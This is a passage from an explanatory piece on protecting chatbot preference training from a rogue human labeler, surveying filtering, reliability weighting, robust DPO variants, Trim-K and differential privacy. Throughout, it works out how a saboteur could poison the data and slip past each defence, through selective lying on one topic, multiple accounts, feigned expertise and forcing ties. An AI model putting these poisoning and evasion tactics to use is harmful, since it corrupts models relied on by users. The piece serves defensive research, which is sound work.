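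Further rounds push R toward zero. By the end, R's consistent lying is useful because R's votes help settle the items on which Ana and Ben disagree.

The method depends on its first guess. If two of the three labelers conspire, they win the opening vote and the honest labeler gets the negative weight. The votes alone can't rule out that the model has the reliable and unreliable labelers reversed, so the developer has to assume that labelers are right more often than wrong.

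A selective liar violates the assumption of fixed error rates. Suppose R lies on all the wool items, which are 5% of the total, and is honest on the rest. R's overall accuracy falls only from 84% to about 81%, so R's votes keep about 86% of an honest labeler's weight, even on wool, where R always lies.

### Workers who follow no error model

In *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014), Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman proposed a method that doesn't assume labelers err at fixed rates. The method, which they expanded in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017), looks for labelers with unusual voting patterns and uses only items on which labelers disagree.

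In the simpler version, the labelers who chose A on a disputed item split one penalty point, and those who chose B split another. If four labelers choose A and one chooses B, the four get 0.25 points each and the one gets a full point. A labeler's score is their average penalty over all the disputed items they judged, and the developer removes the labelers with the highest scores.

A large enough group of liars can defeat this method. Suppose three honest labelers and four liars judge every item, and the liars always vote together for the wrong answer. Each honest labeler gets a third of a penalty point per item and each liar gets a quarter, so the method removes the honest labelers first.

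The second version gives each side's whole point in a dispute to one person on that side, choosing people so that the points are spread as evenly as possible. It then adds up each person's points instead of averaging them. Suppose the four liars vote wrongly on 1,000 items, while 100 honest labelers share the honest work, with three voting on each item. Each side gets 1,000 points, so each liar gets 250 and each honest labeler gets about ten.

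But adding up points also counts against honest people who do a lot of work. That could be a serious problem in a project like Anthropic's, where a few workers produced most of the early data.

Jagabathula and colleagues tested both versions on five real datasets, such as judgments of whether a tweet was positive or negative. Removing up to ten workers with the second version improved accuracy by an average of 9.8% across six ways of combining votes. One of the six was unsuited to these datasets and improved by 30.2%, which raised the average. Simple majority voting improved by 3.7%. These figures use whichever number of removals worked best, which a developer couldn't know without the true answers. Across all the numbers they tried, removing workers lowered accuracy in about 30% of cases and left it the same or better in the rest.

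In a simulation with 100 workers, about 30 of them adversaries, the methods removed ten people. Between 70% and 94% of those removed were adversaries or honest workers with low accuracy. At 70%, the other three were honest people doing good work.

Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that some liars can't be identified from votes alone. In the simplest case, an honest labeler and a liar judge the same items and the liar always votes the opposite way, so either could be the honest one. A group of liars can do the same to an equally large group of honest labelers if they can see the honest labelers' votes. R normally can't see anyone else's votes, so this result matters more for sites with public ratings.

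#### Almost half the labelers as adversaries

If honest labelers do follow a simple error model, the method in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) works even when almost half of the labelers lie however they like, in perfect coordination. At least n/2 + 2 of the n labelers, or 52 out of 100, must be honest and have the same error rate, below 50%, on every item.

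Their method starts from the rate at which two labelers agree. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂ + 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two people's chances of error rise and fall together from item to item. It is zero if either person's error rate is constant. Two honest labelers with error rates of 16% therefore agree 73% of the time, as in the running example.

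Three people with no covariance between them are enough to work out all their error rates. If a₁₂ is the rate at which the first and second agree, and so on, then

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

When all three rates are 73%, the right-hand side is 0.46 and e₁ is 16%. But the developer has to know which three people to trust. Kleindessner and Awasthi search for a group of at least n/2 + 2 people whose agreement rates all fit the formula with zero covariance. Any two groups that large must share at least four members, which rules out a second, false explanation of the same data. The developer can then estimate anyone else's average error rate from how often that person agrees with the group's members.

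This is a strong result, but it would be hard to apply to chatbot comparisons. To halve the guaranteed limit on the error in the estimates, a developer needs 256 times as many shared items, though the method may do better in practice. It also needs labelers to judge some of the same items, although *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) studies a related problem in which some matrix entries are missing and others are corrupted.

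Chatbot comparisons also vary in difficulty, which is a more basic problem. Suppose honest labelers agree perfectly on 46% of items and guess on the rest. Their average error rate is 27%, and if their errors were independent, they would agree about 61% of the time. Instead they agree 73% of the time, because they all guess on the same items. The formula attributes the extra agreement to covariance, so an honest majority would appear to be colluding. Even where the method works, it estimates only R's average error rate, so it can't show that the errors are all about wool.

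### When nobody else has judged the same items

Most users rate private conversations that nobody else sees, so a developer can't compare different users' labels on the same conversation. The developer can still check whether a user's labels fit what a model has learned from everyone else's.

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), with a small model that learned to classify messages as safe or unsafe. They trained it on only 200 messages at a time, about ten per simulated user. The model misclassified 4% of test messages when every user labeled honestly, and 31% when half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

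The most successful filter against these trolls judged both users and individual messages. It split the data into several parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. It removed every user whose labels differed from the predictions too often, then removed any remaining labels that differed. This cut the error rate to 12%, while perfect knowledge of who had lied would have cut it to 8%. Judging only users gave 23%, and judging only messages gave 19% at best.

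The filter worked even though only 54% of the messages it removed came from bad labeling. Losing a good label does little harm compared with keeping a false one, at least when half the users are hostile. When all the users were honest, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

It failed against trolls who submitted only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognize, and marked them all as safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter. Five of the six filters raised it to 28–38%, and the sixth left it unchanged. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed partly because the data lacked correctly labeled messages of this kind. The trolls' local share was 100%, so the model meant to catch them had learned about such messages only from them. A claim about wags would pose the same problem.

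The team also tried their approach on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. Considering a user's other messages again made bad messages easier to identify. But this test looked for hostile messages, not false ratings, and none of the experiments updated a model over several rounds.

All these methods require grouping labels by the person who gave them, so a company that unlinks feedback from user IDs, as Anthropic does, would have to run them before unlinking it.

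#### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to check users when the developer can't choose their questions or ask anyone else for an opinion. The chatbot sometimes shows a user two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and asks which is better. A user who reads both should usually prefer the stronger model's answer, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time.

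Their formula is

chance of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often careful people prefer the stronger model and η (eta) is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for full attention. The developer can estimate μ from a few dozen comparisons that experts have checked. It then works out the spread of attentiveness across all users and each user's place in it, using the same kind of alternating estimation as Dawid and Skene.

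With μ at 0.74, an attentive user picks the stronger model's answer in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a random clicker picks it in about 25. Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, removed the 20% who seemed least attentive, and trained a model with DPO on the remaining labels. Its answers beat the original model's 64% of the time, compared with 60% when they kept everyone. Filtering made no difference when the same model wrote both answers in each comparison.

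The method is designed to detect carelessness. Its scale runs from random to careful and doesn't cover users who choose the worse answer on purpose. A user who always did so would pick the stronger model only about 13 times out of 50, and the developer would probably remove them along with users who click at random. But a user who lied on 5% of items would pick it about 36 times, only one fewer than an honest user. R could lie only about wool and still earn a high score for attentiveness by choosing the stronger model's answer on all other subjects.

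The method also assumes that μ is the same for everyone. If a user mostly asks simple questions that both models answer equally well, their choices will look random however carefully they read. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account. A company might also be reluctant to test its users by showing them answers from a weaker model.

#### Asking the same person twice

Paid labelers can check themselves if the developer gives them some items twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that this avoids the problem of honest people having different tastes, because it compares each labeler only with their own earlier answers. In their model, a labeler repeats an answer with probability

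1/2 + η × (1 − δ)/2

where η is again the share of items they judge carefully and δ measures how much a careful person wavers. If δ is 0.1, a careful labeler repeats 95% of their answers and a random clicker 50%.

The gap may be much smaller in practice, since people who judged the same answers again after three days repeated only 68% of their choices. The test also can't detect a consistent liar, because if R always picks the bleach answer, R will pick it again.

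### Will the developer find out before the next update?

Suppose R's 200 labels arrive evenly over a five-week project with weekly updates, like Anthropic's, and a second labeler judges all 40 of R's items each week. If R always lies, the developer should notice within a day or two, before the first update. If R lies on 20% of items, noticing takes nearly four weeks, and three or four updates will have used R's labels by then. If R lies on 5%, noticing takes more than a year.

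Having experts recheck the labels isn't much faster. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test needs 100 to 500 rechecked labels to tell whether someone is working carefully. Assessing a labeler who produces 1,000 labels a week would mean rechecking a few hundred of them every week. As Liu and colleagues point out, a company that could afford so many expert judgments could have the experts do the labeling. On the fourth dataset, where most comparisons had a clear winner, far fewer rechecked labels were enough.

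Faster loops leave less time to catch R. In the online DeepMind design, R supplies only about two labels every three updates. Even if R always lied and someone else judged all the same items, about nine updates would pass before the developer had six of R's labels to compare.

Late detection still has some value if the developer can undo the damage. If the loop retrains from the original model each time, the developer can delete R's labels before the next round. The data would still include honest labelers' comparisons of answers that R helped to shape, but those votes are at least sincere. In an online loop that never restarts, the developer would have to go back to a copy of the model from before R's first label and repeat all the honest updates since then.

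A developer could instead hold back each new labeler's work until that labeler has passed enough checks. For someone who always lies or clicks at random, that means a delay of a few dozen items. A patient rogue could work honestly until the developer trusts them and then start lying, so the checks would have to continue. If the developer removes R, R can open another account with a clean record.

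## When is an odd labeler wrong, and when only different?

A low agreement rate can mean that a labeler is lying, or that they know something the others don't. Suppose one of the 99 honest labelers in the running example is Vera, a textile conservator, and half the comparisons she judges are about antique carpets. For stains, most labelers prefer answers that recommend soda water and a cloth. Vera knows that water can make old dyes run, so she prefers answers that say to blot the stain dry and call a professional. She agrees with another labeler on 27% of the carpet comparisons and 73% of the rest, which averages to 50%.

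R, who lies on half of all items in this version of the example, also agrees with other labelers 50% of the time. An agreement check would probably flag either of them after about 25 shared items. The developer can't tell from the votes alone which one is the saboteur, because a vote against the majority looks the same whether the majority is right or wrong. Removing both labelers would stop R's lies but leave the model's bad advice to wet antique carpets uncorrected.

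### Error or information?

It makes most sense to treat disagreement as error when someone can check the answer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept the 26 million that passed checks by language models and reward models. Those checks relied partly on human-verified labels. Putting discarded comparisons back into the data with their labels reversed raised the best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards. But the large automatic stage used only comparisons whose original labels didn't come from people, so the result is weak evidence about human dissenters.

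*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues the opposite view: developers treat labelers as noisy sensors of a single truth, when disagreement often reflects who the labelers are. For example, people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group.

In chatbot data, outright error seems to explain only a minority of disagreements between labelers. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements to taste or vague prompts. They found that errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the cases they sampled from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Labelers also disagreed about when and how a chatbot should refuse a request.

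Labelers sometimes disagree because their preferences differ and sometimes because one side is mistaken. If 60% of labelers want a short answer and 40% want a long one, the 40% haven't made a mistake, and the developer has learned that one length won't suit everybody. Whether a web link works, however, is a matter of fact. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred answers containing links that didn't work, so a labeler who tried the links would have been right to disagree with the majority.

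*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) cautions that only some disagreement comes from people who are better informed or directly affected. Vera is an expert on carpets, but her dissent would look the same if she were merely stubborn.

### Filtering can remove a group

Agreement checks can do more harm when the people who disagree have something in common. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual labels with the combined label in one dataset. Agreement scores averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The gap is small compared with the spread within each group, but if the scores followed bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, a cutoff that removed 10% of White annotators would remove about 15% of Black annotators.

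Filters on the text itself can have a similar effect. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) quotes a dataset builder who said that quality filters had removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it wasn't "perfect English". Another complained that majority voting stifles diverse opinions on subjective tasks. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common the problem is.

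Labelers may also change their votes to avoid being filtered out. Munir and colleagues describe workers who give the answer they think the client wants because an honest answer could cost them money. If Vera learned that her pay depended on agreement, she could vote for soda water like everyone else. Her score would rise to 73%, and the developer would unknowingly lose the only informed opinion on antique carpets.

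### Weighting labelers by reliability

A developer can keep every labeler but trust some less. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* with an extended version of the Dawid-Skene model from the previous section. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which can be A, B or a tie. They estimate how often each labeler gives the right verdict in each of these three cases, then average the three rates to get the labeler's reliability score.

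Someone who guessed evenly among the three verdicts would score 0.33. The 227 labelers in MultiPref averaged 0.646. The average for HelpSteer2 was 0.617, with scores from 0.479 to 0.699, but that range doesn't show how much real people differed. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labelers, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first labels as one person's, all the second labels as another's, and so on up to six.

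The scores also depend on things other than skill or honesty. A labeler who picks the better answer in 84% of the pairs that have one, but never calls a tie, scores (0.84 + 0.84 + 0) / 3, or 0.56, well below the MultiPref average. Huang and colleagues found that most MultiPref labelers with scores under 0.4 had labeled too few items for a stable estimate. A developer who banned everyone under 0.4 would mainly ban newcomers and occasional contributors, who could easily include a specialist the developer consults only on rare subjects.

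The method uses reliability twice. It first infers the most likely true preference for each comparison and discards the comparison if that is a tie. It then weights each remaining comparison in the DPO loss by

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh((1 − H) / λ))

where H measures how divided the labelers are, counting reliable ones more heavily. H is 0 when everyone who picked a side agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The setting λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement.

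With λ at 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88. If two labelers outvote Vera and all three have the same reliability, the weight is 0.54. If Vera's reliability is 0.40 and the others' is 0.65, the weight rises to 0.60. Giving Vera a lower reliability therefore makes the model train more heavily on the answer she rejected. The effect is mild, since even an evenly split comparison keeps a weight of 0.5.

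Discarding ties changes the data more. Under simple averaging, about 12% of the comparisons in each dataset were ties. Huang and colleagues' method raised this to 29% for MultiPref and 32% for HelpSteer2. Discarding these comparisons keeps the model from learning confident answers to questions that divide people, but preference training then teaches it nothing about those questions. R could exploit this by voting against good labels until the method treats those comparisons as ties.

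Huang and colleagues added their method to DPO and two related training methods, and tested it using two small language models, two datasets and three benchmark scores. Scores rose in 32 of the 36 comparisons, 15 of those by a statistically significant amount, and fell slightly in the other four. For Llama 3 8B trained on MultiPref with DPO, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

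Reliability scores may explain only part of the gain. Huang and colleagues also tried dropping the comparisons that labelers said they were least sure about. This raised the Arena-Hard result to 45.2%, about half the gain, but slightly lowered one of the other two scores. None of the experiments included a saboteur. The benchmarks also give one score for all users, so they can't show whether a model got better for most users and worse for a few.

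As with the original Dawid-Skene model, R could lie only about wool and still look reliable, while Vera, who disagrees with the crowd on half her items, would look much worse.

### Does the labeler agree with themselves?

Consistency tests avoid this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing people the same item on different days, rewording it, changing the order of the answers, and checking whether someone takes similar positions on related items. If a judgment changes when nothing important has changed, it may not reflect a real preference.

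In their examples, one labeler saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded versions of the same request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Milder inconsistency was common. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of the ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. That figure is rough because it comes from only three pairs of requests.

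Ghafouri and colleagues then studied 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that the labeler had no real preference in 25 of these, mostly because the content gave them no reason to have one. In 14 others, the labeler seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

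Inconsistency had little to do with labelers' demographics, politics or psychology, so a consistency filter may be less likely than an agreement filter to remove a particular group. But in PluriHarms, filtering out the less consistent half of the labelers still makes the combined judgment stricter, because they rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether this would produce a better reward model.

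Vera will pass a consistency test. Unlike someone who clicks at random, she will reject soda water again next week, however the question is worded.

A labeler who lies consistently also passes the test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation with honest labelers. If one labeler takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions.

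A saboteur with a simple rule can be more consistent than an honest labeler. Suppose the honest labelers repeat only 68% of their choices, as people did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and R picks the longer answer every time. If the developer weights each person by how far their repeat rate exceeds 50%, an honest labeler gets 0.18 and R gets 0.50. R's share of the total weight rises from 1% to 2.7%. It would be safer to use consistency only to screen out careless work, without giving perfectly consistent labelers more weight.

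### When a few people supply most of the data

A labeler with unusual tastes matters more if they do a large share of the work, and many well-known datasets depended heavily on a few people. When OpenAI trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web (*WebGPT*, 2021), five of the 56 contractors provided about half the data, an average of 10% each, which is ten times R's share. Anthropic's busiest workers had similar influence, and Bai and colleagues suspected that people who had done the task many times drifted toward more esoteric conversations.

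Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured the effect of such concentration. They studied questions and statements that people had written for three datasets, so their results concern writers rather than people who judge answers. They trained BERT, an early language model, on some writers' work and tested it on other writers' work. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than on a random sample.

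The model had partly learned how particular people write. On two of the three datasets, adding a small number of a prolific writer's questions to the training data raised accuracy on that person's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points, so those questions weren't simply harder. The change was marginal on the third dataset, MNLI, which had far more examples and a more even spread of work.

In OpenBookQA, a writer's share of the questions didn't determine how much leaving them out of training affected accuracy. One writer produced 24% of the questions, and a model trained without those questions did about as well on them as on a random sample. In the same test on a writer who produced 7.8%, accuracy fell by 13.5 points. An unusual style seems to have mattered more than the number of questions a person wrote.

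A more recent example comes from image generators. LAION, a nonprofit that builds open datasets, trained a small model to predict how much people would like an image, then used it to select images from a collection of 5.86 billion. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the selection. The first version of the rating model learned from only 5,000 ratings (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*).

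*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the sources of the ratings for a later version. About 60% of the training images came from a photography contest site and typically had around 200 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-made images from a dataset called SAC, rated by 294 enthusiasts, usually with one rating per image. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%, a set called LAION-Logos. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, chose the model's design and the mix of data partly by his own taste.

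| Dataset | What people supplied | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early assistant | Conversations and comparisons | About 20 people gave 80% |
| WebGPT | Example answers and comparisons | 5 of 56 people gave about 50% |
| SAC | Image ratings | 50 of 294 people gave 87.4% |
| LAION-Logos | Image ratings | 18 people gave all of them |
| CommonsenseQA | Written questions | 5 of 132 people wrote about 70% |
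| OpenBookQA | Written questions | 1 of 84 people wrote 24% |

The finished rating model gave high scores to a narrow range of art. Taylor and colleagues ran it on nearly 250,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Of those that scored 6 or more out of 10, 97% came from five of the museum's 19 departments, and none from the department of African, ancient American and Oceanian art. On a separate collection of paintings, the model gave a score of at least 6.5 to 208 of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, but to only one of the 762 by Picasso.

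These preferences are consistent with the kind of people who supplied the ratings, but the study can't show which raters caused them. Most of the training images had many raters, and the model relied on an existing system for representing images, which may have had its own biases. A direct test would remove one person's labels, retrain the model and compare the results. Neither this study nor the others in the table ran that test on a chatbot.

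### What each remedy gives a rogue

The developer could ask labelers for their reasons. Vera could explain her odd vote by writing that water makes old dyes run, which someone can check. But R could invent a reason or have a chatbot write one, so reasons help only if somebody checks them.

*DpgMedia2019* (2019), a dataset of Dutch news articles rated for political bias, used annotators' reasons in a simpler way. It scored annotators by how often they wrote usable comments and dropped those who rarely did. A dishonest annotator who often wrote usable comments would have passed this check. It chose the cutoff by looking at how much agreement the remaining annotators would reach, so the check still depended partly on agreement.

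In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how labelers read 1,000 comparisons by blurring the text so that labelers had to uncover it with the mouse. Labelers who agreed were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. These patterns could help a developer distinguish a quick guess from a hard decision. They don't reveal motive, though, because R can read both answers carefully before choosing the worse one.

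Expert review is more promising for questions of fact. In a test within the Skywork project, people who saw only the conversation and two answers improved a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. When they also had search engines, AI assistants and written guidance for each item, the gain was 3.2 points. A reviewer who isn't a conservator could quickly find out whether water damages old dyes by using a search engine.

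Expert status gives a rogue more power. If R passes as the only textile expert, the developer may accept R's labels on textiles because nobody else is qualified to dispute them. A reviewer who sees R's label first might also accept it too easily, since Munir and colleagues report that people who check a machine's suggestion tend to confirm it if it looks plausible. So reviewers should probably make their own choice before seeing anyone else's.

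Labelers could also discuss their disagreements. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) found that working together helped annotators understand one another's interpretations. In a discussion, Vera could explain about dyes and perhaps change some votes. R could also change votes by lying persuasively, and the labelers who believed R would then vote wrongly in good faith.

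When labelers differ in taste, a model can try to represent the range of opinion. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer. These were clearly better than standard reward models at telling contested comparisons from agreed ones. When opinions divide, the developer could then have the chatbot ask a follow-up question, such as how long an answer the user wants. But if the chatbot becomes cautious whenever an answer looks contested, R no longer has to win the vote, because a few false votes might be enough to make sound advice look controversial.

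Separate reward models for each group would protect minorities better, but a small group is also easier to take over. Suppose Vera and two other conservators have their own reward model. R needs about 40% of the votes to win a topic, so R could win with two of five accounts, if both pass as conservators and do as much work as the others. The damage would stay within that model, but it would affect the people who most need good advice about antique textiles.

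*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) goes further and predicts each annotator's judgments separately, which preserves minority views that a majority vote would hide. The paper also warns that a developer who wanted only to predict the majority could look for the annotators who disagree with it most and exclude them. That developer could find and remove Vera more easily than if nobody had modeled her opinions.

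## Can the training method cap one labeler's influence?

A developer who can't tell R from Vera could limit how far any one person can move the model. Such limits apply to everyone, so they have drawbacks even when nobody is lying.

### Counting only so many labels per person

The simplest limit is a cap on how many of a person's labels count. A cap of 200 labels per person would change nothing in the running example, because each of the 100 labelers supplies exactly 200. A cap would matter more in a project like Anthropic's, where about 20 workers produced about 80% of the early data. Capping each of them at 1% of the original total would discard 60% of the labels, and each would still supply 2.5% of the remainder.

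A cap per topic works better against R. When R used all 200 labels on wool, the better answer got 168 of 400 labels and lost. If the developer counts at most 20 labels per person on each topic, the better answer gets 168 of 220, or 76%. R needs more than 136 labels to outvote the 200 honest ones, so a much looser cap would also work.

A fixed cap fails on small topics, though, because R can win with seven labels where honest labelers have supplied only ten. The developer could instead cap each labeler at 20% of the labels on a topic, which would leave the better answer with about 67% of the vote whatever the size of the topic. But no rating of wags would count until at least five people had rated them, so a lone expert would have no more influence than R (the median rule has a similar drawback). Either cap also depends on how the developer sorts prompts into topics. If carpets, coats and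 blankets are separate topics, R gets a separate allowance for each.

Capping the number of labels each person can contribute to an update stops R from taking over a few updates in one sitting. The online DeepMind loop trains on 64 labels at a time, so a limit of one label per person would hold R to 1.6% of any update. R could still use all 200 labels by spreading them over 200 of the roughly 313 updates.

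A person with multiple accounts can defeat all these caps. Seven accounts with 20 labels each give them 140 votes on wool, enough to win. Under the 20% rule, three accounts are enough. Opening extra accounts is probably easy on a free chat page and harder for a contractor who has to prove their identity to get paid.

### Losses that expect some wrong labels

A developer can also change the training loss to allow for labeling mistakes. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares two corrections to DPO. It assumes that each label is reversed independently with the same probability f, and that the developer knows f.

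Conservative DPO (cDPO), which practitioners already used, trains on a mixture of both possible labels. It gives a weight of 1 − f to the label as recorded and f to its reverse. Robust DPO (rDPO), their own method, subtracts the reversed label's loss instead:

rDPO loss = ((1 − f) × loss as recorded − f × loss if reversed) / (1 − 2f)

Averaged over random mistakes, this equals the loss that DPO would have had on correct labels.

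In the running example, honest labelers are wrong 16% of the time, so f is 0.16. The table applies the formulas to a single pair of answers using this value. The third column is the change in total pull when R replaces an honest vote with a false one. The last two columns give the trained model's probability that the better answer wins.

| Loss | Pull of a label the model gave a 10% chance | Effect of one false vote | After an honest vote of 84% | After R's attack on wool (42%) |
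|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 1.00 | 84% | 42% |
| cDPO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 73% | 45% |
| rDPO | 1.14 | 1.47 | 100% | 38% |

R wins on wool under all three losses because they treat every label alike and so can't change which answer has the majority. cDPO makes the model less sure of every result, including the correct ones. rDPO treats the 16% of dissenting votes as mistakes and pushes the model toward certainty, which is reasonable only if they are mistakes rather than differences in taste. It also increases the influence of each of R's false labels by about 47%.

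Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a reversed label does more harm under rDPO than under ordinary DPO, but they rely on correct labels outnumbering reversed ones. In one test, they used 10,000 comparisons to train a small model to write positive movie reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. After 1,000 steps, the rDPO model scored 0.99 out of 1 for positive sentiment, the same as a model trained on clean labels. DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83.

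This method still needs more labels when some are wrong. In the simplified log-linear setting, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels at error rate f as DPO needs with clean labels. That is about 2.2 times as many at an error rate of 16% and 25 times at 40%.

The correction works because random mistakes weaken every signal in the data by the same factor, 1 − 2f, so dividing by that factor restores the original strength. But a saboteur's false labels push the model in one direction, and the division strengthens that push too, by 2.5 times if the developer sets f at 0.3.

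### Dropping the comparisons that could do the most harm

Yang and colleagues showed that reversing a label shifts a log-linear model's training step by a fixed amount, and they based a defense called Trim-K on this result. The size of the shift depends only on how much the two answers' features differ, so the developer can calculate it for every comparison before training, without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K drops the K comparisons with the largest shifts and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps those K comparisons but gives them less weight.

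K has to be at least the number of false labels. A K of 200 is enough to cover R, but ten conspirators who each label as much as R would require a K of 2,000, which is a tenth of the data. The protection depends on the total number of false labels, regardless of who submits them, so R gains nothing by splitting 200 labels among many accounts.

The guarantee covers any choice of up to K reversed labels. Compared with ordinary DPO on clean data, the average training step changes by at most

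bias from trimming + K × s / (N − K)

where N is the number of comparisons and s is the highest score among those the developer keeps. For R, the second part is about 1% of s.

This offers limited reassurance because the first part can be large. Yang and colleagues give a limit on it that uses only the scores. Using that limit, the total is always higher than the simplest limit for plain DPO, which is the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. If all scores were equal, the total would be about three times as high. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that trimming helps, though the actual bias may be far smaller, and Yang and colleagues say the theorem isn't meant to rank methods.

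Their experiments are more informative. They used a log-linear model and 160,000 comparisons drawn from Reddit, and reversed 30% of the labels in three ways. The table shows the KL divergence, over 100 possible answers per prompt, between each method's model and one trained by plain DPO on clean labels. Lower is better.

| Method | Random reversals | Reversals of the highest-scoring pairs | Reversals chosen to reach a target |
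|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with an extra drift penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO was the best of these methods against random errors and much the worst against a targeted attack, where it did almost four times as badly as no defense at all. A developer who had tested it only on random noise would have chosen exactly the wrong method for a saboteur.

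Trim-K did very well in the middle column, but that attack reversed exactly the comparisons that Trim-K drops. The targeted attacker chose labels that together pushed training toward a particular bad model, and Trim-K removed only 42% of them. It also discarded many honest comparisons, so it did slightly worse than plain DPO.

The drift penalty helped most against the targeted attack, but even with no attack it left the model 0.069 away from the clean result. Overestimating K also moves the model away from that result. When Yang and colleagues trained on clean data but set K at 30%, Trim-K left the model 0.018 away.

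Against a single rogue labeler, Trim-K with the penalty probably does more harm than good. In smaller tests on three datasets, a targeted attack on 5% of the labels left plain DPO 0.010 to 0.015 from the clean model, while Trim-K with the penalty was 0.024 to 0.039 away. The defense clearly helped only when the attack reached 20% of the labels or more, and R has 1%. But the measure averages over many prompts, so it could miss serious damage on one topic.

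Yang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't extend to full language models, where the effect of reversing a label changes during training. In a preliminary test on a tiny neural network, recalculating the scores every 500 steps slightly improved the results.

### Privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy is a standard for protecting the people whose data goes into a calculation. It requires that the result would have been almost as likely without any one person's contribution, so that nobody can work out from the result what that person said. This also limits how much damage any one person can do to the result.

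In its pure form, user-level privacy guarantees that changing all of one user's labels multiplies the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy level. Suppose that when R labels honestly, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that recommends bleach for wool. If R lies, that chance is at most about 2.7% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3. At ε = 8 the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the bad outcome could become almost certain without violating the guarantee.

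This kind of limit is unusually strong because it covers every lie R could tell, on any topic, with or without a secret trigger. But it weakens quickly with extra accounts. Two accounts at ε = 1 raise the limit to 7.4%, and five make it useless.

#### Why protecting single labels isn't enough

Many private training methods protect each label separately. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results close to ordinary DPO's with this protection, but it leaves user-level protection and interactive feedback to future work. R has 200 labels, and the multipliers compound across them, so a combined ε of 1 requires an ε of 0.005 for each label.

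The simplest way to protect a label is randomized response, which reverses it at random with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, show that this shrinks the effective number of labels by a factor of

((e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1))²

With ε set to 1 per label, 20,000 noisy labels carry about as much information as 4,300 labels without noise. Limiting a person with 200 labels to a total ε of 1 means setting ε to 0.005 per label. At that setting, the 20,000 labels carry as much information as an eighth of one label without noise, so the method is unworkable for limiting that person's influence.

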